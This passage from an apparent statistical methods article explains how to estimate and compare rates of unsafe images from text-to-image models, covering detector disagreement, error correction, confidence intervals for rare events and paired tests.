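| 256 × 16 | Friedrich and colleagues, repeat experiment | 3.2 | 0.8 | Any-of-k rates up to 16, r, a fair ranking | A precise rate for new prompts |
| 200 × 20 | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 3.6 | 0.8 | Any-of-k rates up to 20, r, a fair ranking | A precise rate for new prompts |

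Generating ten images per I2P prompt instead of one takes 42,327 more images and narrows the margin for new prompts only from 1.0 to 0.8 points. Using 10,000 prompts with one image each gives a slightly narrower margin than the ten-image design, with about a fifth of the images. Ten images per prompt are much more worthwhile for estimating the rate on I2P itself, where they cut the margin from 0.7 to 0.2 points.

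A study with one image per prompt can't calculate the same-list margin, because that requires r. It can safely report the margin for new prompts instead, which is always at least as large.

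## How the harm detector changes the rate

More prompts and more seeds narrow the margin of error, but they can't make up for a detector that mislabels images. Friedrich and colleagues ran four detectors on the same images, 10,000 from each of six models. Each model combines one of three text encoders, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, with either the original training images or those left after filtering with LlavaGuard. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to respond less to unsafe content. LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma are moderation models from Meta and Google. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector flagged.

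| Detector | T5-Gemma, filtered | T5-Gemma, original | CLIP, filtered | CLIP, original | SafeCLIP, filtered | SafeCLIP, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 19.3 | 22.9 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.2 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

For every model, the highest rate among the four detectors is more than twice the lowest. But the detectors rank all six models in the same order, except for one tie from the Stable Diffusion checker. With every encoder, all four give the filtered model a lower rate than the unfiltered one.

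The size of the differences varies with the detector. With filtered training images, replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP lowers the rate of unsafe images by 42% when measured with LlavaGuard, 58% with LlamaGuard-3 and 36% with the Stable Diffusion checker.

A fixed factor can't convert one detector's rates into another's. LlamaGuard-3 has some of the lowest rates in the table, but it flagged 12.8% of the 7.9 million training images, which other image generators had made, while the other three detectors flagged 1.2% to 2.4%. On 1.5 million real photographs, LlamaGuard-3 flagged only 3.4%.

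### Thresholds, versions and body parts

The same detector can give very different rates depending on how researchers configure it. With NudeNet, they choose a threshold between 0 and 1, and only detections that score above it count. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results at a threshold of 0.45 in *VisualErase*, a method for removing concepts such as nudity from Stable Diffusion. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) use 0.6 in *SHIFT*, a similar method for the FLUX models. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) use 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, because they found too many false positives at lower values.

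Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, change the NudeNet configuration between benchmarks to match earlier papers. For Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, they use version 2 and count four classes: exposed female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia and anus. For three other adversarial sets, they use version 3.4 with a threshold of 0.45 and also count bare buttocks and exposed male chests. When they test FLUX instead of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they raise the threshold to 0.6.

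This makes sense for comparing a new method with published ones on the same benchmark, since every method in a column is judged the same way. Comparing columns is riskier, because a picture of a shirtless man can count as nudity in one column and not in another.

Papers report the threshold more often than any other detector setting, but it may not be the most important one. Three papers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 1,000 adversarial prompts of MMA-Diffusion. With a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet flagged 95.7% of the images for Jain and colleagues and 70.9% for Xiang and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 87.1% for Kil and colleagues. Raising the threshold on a fixed set of images can only remove flags, so the threshold can't explain why Kil and colleagues got a higher rate than Xiang and colleagues. The differences could come from the class list, the NudeNet version or the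 generation settings. New seeds alone are unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between the two rates at 0.45, because each rate covers 1,000 prompts.

### Counting detections, images or categories

Konovalova and colleagues report that their method reduces NudeNet detections on I2P from 612 to 105. One image can contain several detections, so the number of unsafe images may be lower. If they made one image for each of the 4,703 prompts, at most 13.0% of images contained nudity before the method was applied and at most 2.2% after. If unsafe images averaged three detections each, the rate before would be about 4.3%.

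The number of detections and the number of unsafe images can change by different amounts. Suppose 100 images each show three exposed body parts, and a safety method covers two of the three in every image. The number of detections falls by two thirds, but all 100 images still count as unsafe because each shows one exposed part.

Vision-language models raise a similar problem because they often return more than two labels. Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to label each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant (showing nothing related to the kind of harm in question). Their headline "safety rate" counts partial violations as safe. When they tested their own safety method on 60 I2P prompts about self-harm, 28% of images were full violations and 48% were partial ones. The unsafe rate is therefore 28% if partial violations count as safe, or 77% if they count as unsafe.

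### Combining detectors

A researcher who runs two detectors and counts an image as unsafe when either flags it misses fewer unsafe images but gets more false positives than with one detector. Counting an image only when both flag it has the opposite effect. For example, if each detector catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, the "either" rule catches 96% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 9.8% of safe ones, while the "both" rule catches 64% and wrongly flags 0.25%.

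Real detectors can disagree enough for this choice to dominate the result. Friedrich and colleagues ran the other three detectors on the 7.8 million training images that LlavaGuard had passed. At least one of the three flagged 14.7% of them, at least two flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.09%. If the detectors had flagged images independently, the first figure would have been about 15.4%, so they mostly flagged different images.

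### When NudeNet flags images without nudity

Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged images from their modified model that didn't seem to show any nudity. They designed a stricter test, which counts an image only if female breasts or nipples, genitalia, an anus or bare buttocks are recognizable. They prompt LlavaGuard with two questions, one about visible anatomy and one about whether the image as a whole is a nude. Both answers must be a sufficiently clear yes, and either the first must be especially clear or NudeNet's score must be at least 0.70.

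They applied both tests to 118 cases in which an attack tried to make the model produce nudity again. A case counts as unsafe if either the ordinary output or the attack's output is positive. NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, and the stricter test flagged none. The examples they show of NudeNet's false positives include:

- blurred patches that resemble censorship, which the model itself had generated;
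- male torsos and people who were covered up;
- abstract textures that vaguely resemble a body;
- armor, puppets and unrelated objects.

The male torsos are partly a matter of definition, since Jain and colleagues deliberately count exposed male chests. The others look like plain errors.

The new, stricter test is a little suspicious because it makes its designers' own method look better. With NudeNet, their method's rate under this attack is 30.5%, which is worse than the rates of three competitors, but with the new test it gets a perfect score. The ranking is rough, since most of the competitors' percentages only fit a set of 142 cases. However, the designers set the test's thresholds using 83 images they had labeled without knowing which model made each one. The test flagged 15 of the 19 unsafe images and none of the 64 safe ones. It probably does somewhat worse on new images, because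 they tuned it on these.

Missed nudity is unlikely to explain the gap. If ten of the 36 flagged cases had really shown nudity, and the test had about a one-in-five chance of missing each one independently, the chance of it missing all ten would be less than one in a million. The main exception would be if the test systematically misses the kind of nudity this model produces.

The two tests also give different rates for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. On ordinary prompts about nudity, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of cases and the stricter test flagged 35.6%. Adjusting the stricter test's figure for the fifth of cases it misses raises it to only 45%.

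Changing the detector can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Kil and colleagues rescored their images with NudeNet and compared the results with Qwen3-VL's labels. On 151 adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of images from a combination of two existing methods, SAFREE and SGF, and 9.3% from their own method. Qwen3-VL found full violations in 25.8% of the SAFREE and SGF images and 2.6% of the images from their own method. The same reversal occurred on all three of their other nudity benchmarks.

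This may be because the combination of SAFREE and SGF uses NudeNet while generating images, so it may avoid what NudeNet detects without avoiding nudity in general. Here too, the newer evaluation favors the researchers' own method. But a detector that is part of a safety method is a poor measure of how well that method works.

### Correcting a rate for detector errors

If one knows how often a detector is wrong, one can correct the rate. Let θ be the true share of unsafe images, as careful people would label them. The detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe images that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe images that it passes. The flagged rate q then has two parts, correct flags and false positives:

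q = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires Se + Sp > 1, meaning the detector flags a larger share of unsafe images than of safe ones.

In Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false positive rate of their combined detector at about 9%, the share of I2P images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that it still flagged at the strongest setting of their safety method. Sp is therefore about 0.91. The formula also needs a sensitivity, assumed here to be 90%. The table below shows how the corrected rate changes if the false positive rate is slightly lower or higher than 9%.

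| Setting of Safe Latent Diffusion | Flagged | Corrected, 7% false positives | Corrected, 9% false positives | Corrected, 11% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Weak | 29% | 26.5% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Medium | 19% | 14.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Strong | 13% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Maximum | 9% | 2.4% | 0% | −2.5% |

The zero in the bottom row only reflects an assumption. Schramowski and colleagues arrived at their 9% false positive rate by assuming that most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting were harmless. The negative rate next to the zero is impossible. The false positive rate on those images can't be as high as 11%, because the detector flagged only 9% of them in total.

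A different sensitivity would multiply all the corrected rates in a column by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect relative comparisons. In the raw figures, the strong setting appears to remove two thirds of the unsafe images. After correcting for a 9% false positive rate, the reduction is 87%, whatever the sensitivity. A detector with many false positives therefore tends to make a good safety method look worse than it is, if the false positive rate stays the same when the method is on.

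Using a single false positive rate for all of I2P is a simplification. At the maximum setting, the detector flagged 6% of images for sexual content and 14% for violence. If those flags are mostly false, the violence rate needs a much larger correction than the sexual content rate.

### Why low rates suffer most

With Safe Latent Diffusion off, raising the false positive rate from 7% to 11% lowers the corrected rate by less than a tenth. At the strong setting, the same change lowers it by about two thirds. When few images are unsafe, nearly all the images are safe ones that the detector could wrongly flag, so false positives can outnumber correct flags. With 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity, 87% of flagged images are unsafe if the true rate is 40%, but only 9% are if the true rate is 1%.

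Detector errors make it hard to estimate how often ordinary use produces unsafe images. On 1,000 harmless prompts, LlavaGuard flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images from the seven main models that Friedrich and colleagues trained, with no clear relation to how many unsafe images were in the training data. They regard this roughly 1% as detector noise. The true rate could be zero or nearly 1%, and a person would have to look at the handful of flagged images to tell, which would take a few minutes.

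### The correction has its own margin of error

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of images that people have labeled, so they are uncertain too. To a good approximation, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ Var(q) + (1 − θ)² · Var(Sp) + θ² · Var(Se) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term is the usual sampling variance, which should account for clustering when there are several images per prompt. The other two terms come from the labeled images. When θ is small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The denominator is less than 1 for any imperfect detector, which widens the interval further.

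Kil and colleagues provide realistic error rates for one harm detector, Qwen3-VL. They asked 20 people to label images covering eight kinds of harm, and kept the 328 images with at least three votes. The majority judged 34 of these to be full violations, and Qwen3-VL caught 32 of them. But it labeled 85 images as full violations in total, so the other 53 were false positives. That gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 82%.

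Suppose a detector with these error rates flags 25% of 1,000 images, each from a different prompt. The 95% margin of error on this uncorrected rate is 2.7 points. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the rate to 9.2% and widens the margin to 6.4 points. About two thirds of the corrected rate's variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Generating a million images instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to about 5.3 points, so labeling more images by hand would be a better use of effort.

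The uncorrected margin is narrower, but it surrounds the wrong number.

A more serious problem arises if the labeled images come from a different source than the images being measured. Qwen3-VL found full violations in only 1.4% of the images that the method by Kil and colleagues produced on one nudity benchmark. Correcting this rate gives about −22%, which is far outside any margin of error. A detector can't wrongly flag 18% of the safe images in a set if it flags only 1.4% of the set. It must make such errors much less often on nudity than on the eight kinds of harm together, which fits its closer agreement with people on sexual content.

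It is safer to label a random sample of the flagged images and a random sample of the unflagged ones from the study itself. One can then skip sensitivity and specificity and calculate

θ = q · (unsafe share of flagged sample) + (1 − q) · (unsafe share of unflagged sample).

A sample of the images the detector passed is easy to forget, but it can change the estimated rate a lot. If a detector passes 90% of images and 2% of those are unsafe, the missed images account for 1.8 percentage points of the true rate.

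### Image quality can change the errors

A detector's error rates also depend on what the images look like. This complicates comparisons between sampling settings, because changing the guidance scale or step count can alter image quality as well as content.

Friedrich and colleagues saved copies of a model during its training on the filtered images and tested them on 4,000 prompts. After an eighth of its training, the model produced pure noise, and LlavaGuard flagged none of it. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the images after a quarter of the training and 15.6% at the end. The partly trained model may have produced more disturbing pictures, since a badly drawn body can look like an injured one, or LlavaGuard may be less reliable on malformed images. When the researchers fine-tuned another model for too long, its images degraded into artifacts that also triggered the detector.

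Poor image quality can also lower the measured rate. Kil and colleagues show images that overly strong safety guidance had reduced to noise. NudeNet passed them because they contained no recognizable person. They also tested Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting on 60 prompts about self-harm. Q16 flagged only 8 of the 60 images, which makes the method look more successful than it was. Qwen3-VL labeled only 3 as safe or partial violations, and the other 57 as either full violations or showing nothing relevant.

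The direction of the error is hard to predict because the detector passes pure noise as safe but can wrongly flag images with blur or distorted anatomy. If someone cuts the number of sampling steps and the flagged rate rises by three percentage points, the model may be producing more unsafe images, or the detector may be wrongly flagging more of the rougher ones. Labeling a few hundred images by hand at each setting, instead of only at the default, would help distinguish these explanations.

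## Confidence intervals when unsafe images are rare

A study of a fairly safe model may find only two or three unsafe images, or none. The textbook 95% interval for independent images then stops working. Its margin is proportional to √( p̂(1 − p̂) ), where p̂ is the unsafe share, so with no unsafe images the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many images were generated. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% will produce this result in 37% of studies with 1,000 images. With two unsafe images in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, which includes impossible negative rates.

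A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, a 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of samples. The interval from such a sample ends just above 0.5% with 591 observations but just below it with 592, so it no longer contains the true rate.

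### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at p instead of at p̂. With X unsafe images among N and z = 1.96, its limits are

(X + z²/2) / (N + z²) ± [ z√N / (N + z²) ] · √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4N) ).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which X or more unsafe images would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which X or fewer would. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q, the limits are

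B(0.025; X, N − X + 1) and B(0.975; X + 1, N − X),

with a lower limit of 0 when X = 0.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95%:

B(0.025; X + ½, N − X + ½) and B(0.975; X + ½, N − X + ½),

again with a lower limit of 0 when X = 0.

| Interval | 0 unsafe in 1,000 | 2 unsafe in 1,000 |
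|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.08% to 0.48% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.055% to 0.73% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.024% to 0.72% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.25% | 0.042% to 0.64% |

The Wilson interval is accurate for most rates but less so very close to zero. With 1,000 images and a true rate just under 0.018%, about 16% of studies find at least one unsafe image, and their whole interval lies above the true rate, so coverage falls to about 84%. Brown and colleagues correct this by using lower limits from the Poisson distribution, which would change the table's lower limit of 0.055% to 0.036%.

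The Jeffreys interval has a similar problem. Its upper limit is too low when the sample contains no unsafe images, so coverage falls to about 90% for true rates just above 0.25%. Using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for such samples fixes this.

A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but often more, so it is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. The simplest form of Agresti-Coull adds two unsafe and two safe images to the data, then applies the textbook formula.

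That advice is for rates anywhere between 0 and 1. For zero unsafe images in 1,000, the Agresti-Coull interval starts at −0.08%, so it seems a poor choice here. In a safety study, an upper limit that is too low is usually worse than one that is slightly too high, which favors the Clopper-Pearson interval used in the examples below.

### The rule of three

When a study finds nothing, the lower limit is zero and only the upper bound matters. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n independent images would have a 5% chance of all being safe:

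(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean images from different prompts, the approximate bound is 0.3%, and the exact value is 0.299%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of 10% on the complication rate, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

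The rule of three gives a one-sided upper bound of 3/n, with a 5% risk of being too low. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval has only a 2.5% risk of being too low, so the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for zero events is higher, at about 3.7/n.

### No unsafe images from repeated prompts

Suppose a study makes ten images for each of 100 prompts and finds none unsafe. The rule of three with n = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the unsafe rate, but it assumes independent images, and images from the same prompt aren't independent. If the intraclass correlation r is 0.48, close to the 0.49 fitted earlier to the 256 prompts, the design effect is 5.3. The 1,000 images are equivalent to about 188 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.6%.

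*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) adapts exact binomial intervals to survey data in much the same way. When there are zero events, the design effect has to come from a source other than the data, because the formula for estimating r divides zero by zero.

Observing a few unsafe images hardly helps in estimating r. If two of the 1,000 images are unsafe, the estimate is 0.11 when both come from the same prompt and about zero when they come from different prompts. The estimated design effect is therefore 2 or 1 depending on which prompt produced a single image.

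Using a value of r from a study with more unsafe images is also risky. The 0.49 comes from a set where 15.6% of images were unsafe. On harmless prompts, r could be near zero if the few flags are random detector errors, or much higher if one prompt in a thousand nearly always produces unsafe images.

Bounding the two rates doesn't require r. The study ran 100 independent prompts and none produced an unsafe image, so the rule of three with n = 100 bounds the any-of-10 rate at 3%. The per-image rate can't be higher than the any-of-10 rate, so the same bound applies to it, however the images cluster.

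The design effect is also only an approximation here, because it describes the variance of an estimated rate and not the chance of seeing nothing. If the p_i follow a beta distribution and the average rate is small, K clean images from one prompt are worth

Σ_j d / (d + j), for j = 0, …, K − 1, with d = (1 − r)/r,

independent images. For r = 0.48 and K = 10, this is about 3.0, so the whole study is worth about 304 images and the bound is 1.0%.

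Another option is to treat r as unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a Bayesian model for language-model tests with clustered questions. The model assumes a beta distribution within the benchmark, gives equal prior weight to every average rate from 0 to 1, and lets d vary around 1, which makes the prior median of r about 0.59. Of the methods they tried, including clustered standard errors, only this one reached the intended coverage for clustered data in simulations with few questions.

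| Assumption about the 100 × 10 images | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All images are independent | 0.3% |
| r = 0.48, beta distribution | 1.0% |
| r = 0.48, design effect | 1.6% |
| r unknown, starting assumptions of Bowyer and colleagues | 1.8% |
| None | 3.0% |

A researcher without good evidence about r should report the 3% upper bound. If the goal is to bound the rate, a better design is 1,000 prompts with one image each, which would have given an upper bound of 0.3% without any assumption about clustering.

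The bootstrap can't give a useful confidence interval when a study finds no unsafe images. It resamples the study's own labels, so if all of them are "safe", every resample has a rate of zero, whether one resamples images or whole prompts. Its upper limit is also too low when two of 1,000 independent images are unsafe. The bootstrap interval is then 0% to 0.5%, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.72%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples generally.

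### Two low rates from InGuard

*InGuard* includes a benchmark of 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote from real pictures. The researchers ran every prompt once on each of five image generators, always with seed 42. Another vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labeled the images for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob.

The researchers also report how often a risk appeared when the prompt's label didn't include it. Across the five generators, these rates range from 0.03% (images showing a protected character, on 7,501 prompts that didn't ask for one) to 3.20% (gory images, on 7,896 prompts without a gore label). Each rate presumably counts only the one risk, since the 7,501 prompts include pornographic and gory ones.

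Only one whole number of images fits each percentage:

| | Protected character | Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 2 of 7,501 | 253 of 7,896 |
| Rate | 0.027% | 3.20% |
| 95% interval | 0.003% to 0.096% | 2.83% to 3.62% |
| Expected per million images | 267 | 32,000 |
| 95% interval per million | 32 to 963 | 28,300 to 36,200 |

For the protected characters, the upper limit of the confidence interval is 30 times the lower limit, even though the study ran more than 7,000 prompts. The interval is this wide because only two images were unsafe, and the relative precision of a low rate depends mostly on the number of unsafe images.

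Both intervals treat the prompts as independent, but the vision-language model wrote English and Chinese prompts from the same source picture, so some may be near-translations of each other. In the worst case, all the prompts form such pairs and both flagged images come from one pair. There is then only one independent event in about 3,750 source pictures, and the upper limit rises from 0.096% to about 0.15%. Neither interval accounts for variation between seeds, because all the images share one seed.

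*InGuard* cautions that these are rates of flagged content, not independently measured false positive rates of Qwen3.7-Plus. The flags can be correct, because a prompt about a fight gets no gore label if it describes no injury, but the generator may still add blood. The labeling rules count any visible blood as gore, as well as skeletons and zombies.

The researchers checked roughly 1,000 labeled images by hand and found the labels more than 98% accurate. That supports the benchmark's high rates but is not precise enough for these low ones. A false positive rate of 1% would be consistent with the audit and could account for about 77 of the 253 gory images. A person would have to look at all 253 to find out how many are mislabeled, and at only two images to check the other rate.

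### From a benchmark to real traffic

If each request makes one image, multiplying the rate and its interval limits by a million gives the expected number of unsafe images per million requests and the limits on that number. If none of 1,000 independent images is unsafe, the upper limit is 3,000 per million. If the 1,000 images instead come from 100 prompts with ten images each, and r is unknown, the upper limit is 30,000 per million. A busy service could therefore produce many unsafe images a day even if its model produced none in a benchmark.

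These intervals describe uncertainty about the average number of unsafe images per million requests. The number in any particular million also varies by chance. If the average is 267 and requests are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 235 and 299.

All of this applies to requests that resemble the benchmark. *InGuard* includes some harmless prompts written to be close to a forbidden category and limits the number of similar prompts. Real users may send the same popular prompt thousands of times. They also retry and rephrase after seeing a result.

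Friedrich and colleagues say that their mostly adversarial test set doesn't reflect typical use either, although many of its prompts come from sites such as Civitai, where people share generated images. One can reweight their results for another mix of prompts. For the model with the most unsafe training data, LlavaGuard flagged 5 of 1,000 images on harmless prompts and 29.2% on adversarial ones. If w is the adversarial share of real requests, the expected rate is

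(1 − w) · 0.5% + w · 29.2%.

The estimate is about 5,300 flagged images per million if one request in a thousand is adversarial, and 19,400 if one in twenty is. Because only five images from harmless prompts were flagged, the confidence interval for their rate is wide, from 0.16% to 1.16%. Across that interval, the estimate of 5,300 ranges from 1,900 to 11,900.

Even with a perfectly measured w, the estimate could be wrong, because a company's adversarial users may write different prompts from those in the test set. Generating images for a random sample of the requests the company receives would avoid this problem, at least until its users' habits change.

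### When the rate is one in a million

The rule of three requires three million clean images from different prompts to show that a rate is below one in a million. Generating and classifying them would take about 580 GPU-hours and cost around $1,750, at the 0.7 seconds per image estimated earlier. Finding three million suitable prompts may be harder. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 3,000 safe images, which people would have to review.

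Three methods can give an answer with fewer images, but each depends on an assumption that the images themselves barely test.

**Bayesian priors** add information from outside the study. If the researcher describes prior knowledge with a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the updated distribution after X of N images are unsafe has parameters a + X and b + N − X. If no images are unsafe, the estimated rate is a / (a + b + N).

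*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But an older agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. If we expect a similar rate for the new agent, and are 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

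For an image generator, an earlier version of the same model would take the place of the older agent. This assumes that the new version resembles the earlier one. If the company has changed the training data or removed a filter, that assumption is weak, and the low bound mostly reflects what the researcher believed beforehand.

Even supposedly neutral priors can give different upper bounds. With zero unsafe images in 1,000, the 95% upper bound is 0.30% under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely and 0.19% under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues argue that such priors are unrealistic for rare events because they assign a 50% probability to rates above one half.

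They also warn that a cautious bound can backfire in a later calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder, in a screening program with about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false positive rate gave only a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average of their updated distribution gave 5.3%.

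The same can happen with a harm detector. Suppose it flags none of 300 safe images, so its false positive rate is probably below 1%. If it flags 1.2% of a model's images and the researcher subtracts the full 1% to be careful, the model will look much safer than the evidence warrants.

**Importance sampling** deliberately generates more images where unsafe ones are likely, then gives them less weight. If real requests follow a distribution π and the researcher draws prompts from another distribution h, the estimate is

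(1/N) · Σ_i Y_i · π(t_i) / h(t_i),

where t_i is the i-th prompt and Y_i is 1 if its image is unsafe. The method requires known weights, and h must include every kind of prompt that can produce an unsafe image.

In an invented example, a prompt classifier marks 1% of a company's requests as risky. The company generates images for 5,000 risky requests and 5,000 others, and finds 250 unsafe images among the risky ones and none among the rest. The estimated rate across all requests is 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05%. But by the rule of three, the rate among the other requests could be as high as 0.06%, so the upper limit for the total is roughly 0.11%.

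An ordinary random sample of 10,000 requests with five unsafe images would give the same estimate, with a lower limit of 0.016% and an upper limit of 0.12%. Importance sampling has raised the lower limit to about 0.04% but has barely changed the upper one. To reduce the upper limit, the company needs many more images from the requests that look harmless, or good reason to believe that those requests are harmless.

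One can also apply importance sampling to the starting noise by shifting it toward seeds that have produced unsafe images. This works if most of the noise that leads to unsafe images lies in that direction. If some lies elsewhere, samples will rarely land there, and those that do can have very large weights. With a shift of three standard deviations, an unsafe image from noise equally far on the opposite side would count about 700,000 times.

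**Extrapolation from detector scores** is possible because many detectors compute a numerical score before assigning a label. Suppose that, among 10,000 images from different prompts, 400 score above 0 on some open-ended scale, 80 above 1 and 16 above 2. The count falls about fivefold with each extra point. If the detector's threshold is 4 and no image reaches it, continuing the pattern for two more points gives 16/25, or 0.64, expected images per 10,000. This is equivalent to 64 per million, compared with the rule of three's upper bound of 300 per million.

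Extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues beyond the observed scores. This is plausible if unsafe images are more extreme versions of borderline ones, such as pictures with gradually less clothing. It fails if a model usually produces harmless landscapes but occasionally a fully explicit image, because the landscapes' scores can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Even a correct extrapolation predicts only how often the detector would flag an image, including false positives.

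A researcher can test the extrapolation on a less safe model, where the rate of unsafe images is high enough to measure directly. They can fit the pattern to 10,000 images, predict the rate above a high threshold, and check the prediction by generating a million more. Even if the prediction is accurate, the safer model's scores may not follow the same pattern.

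## Comparing two generators or two safety methods

Most studies measure unsafe rates to find out which of two models or safety methods is safer. This can be easier to answer than how unsafe either of them is. If both run on the same prompts, a list that happens to contain many risky prompts raises both rates, and the difference between them changes much less. This is a paired comparison, and the variance of the difference is

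Var(R_A − R_B) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2 · Cov(R_A, R_B).

The covariance between the two estimated rates is zero if each model gets its own random sample of prompts, and positive if the models share prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both models have an unsafe rate of p and each makes one image for each of n shared prompts. If ρ is the correlation between their labels on the same prompt, the variance of the difference between the estimated rates is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n. For two runs of the same model with fresh seeds, ρ equals the intraclass correlation r. With the r of 0.49 fitted earlier, sharing prompts roughly halves the variance for two very similar models, without requiring more images.

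### Counting the prompts where the models differ

Here is an invented result for two models on the same 1,000 prompts, with one image each:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 739 | 61 |
| A unsafe | 91 | 109 |

Model A has an unsafe rate of 20% (95% interval 17.5% to 22.5%) and model B has a rate of 17% (14.7% to 19.3%). The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference could be due to chance. An unpaired test gives p = 0.08, which is consistent with that conclusion.

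But the models gave the same result on 848 prompts, which can't tell us which one is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 152. If the models were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b prompts unsafe only for A and c unsafe only for B, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (91 − 61)² / 152 = 5.9,

which gives p = 0.015. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 5.4 points, compared with −0.4 to 6.4 if one ignores the pairing.

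When few prompts are discordant, an exact binomial test is better than the normal approximation. If eight discordant prompts split seven to one, the normal approximation gives p = 0.03, but the exact value is 0.07. Bowyer and colleagues also warn against normal approximations for paired comparisons on small question sets, and recommend a Bayesian method.

Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on 7.94 million images and another on a random million of them, with the same share of unsafe images in both sets. On the same 10,000 prompts, the models produced 2,062 and 2,147 unsafe images, respectively. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.145) and concludes that filtering works as well at the smaller scale. The test did not pair the results by prompt, which may matter for this conclusion.

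That p-value comes from an unpaired chi-squared test. If the labels correlate at 0.49, about 1,700 prompts are discordant and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04. The published totals don't include the number of discordant prompts, but someone with access to the released images and labels could count them. The unpaired interval runs from 0.3 points fewer unsafe images to 2.0 points more, so even the unpaired result doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs.

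### One difference per prompt

When there are several images per prompt, one calculates each model's flagged share for prompt i and subtracts:

d_i = p̂_A,i − p̂_B,i.

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by √n. A bootstrap gives about the same answer if it resamples prompts and keeps both models' images for each prompt together. An any-of-K rate has one yes or no per prompt and model, so McNemar's test still works. However, the any-of-K rate can favor a different model than the average difference does, as happened with SAeUron.

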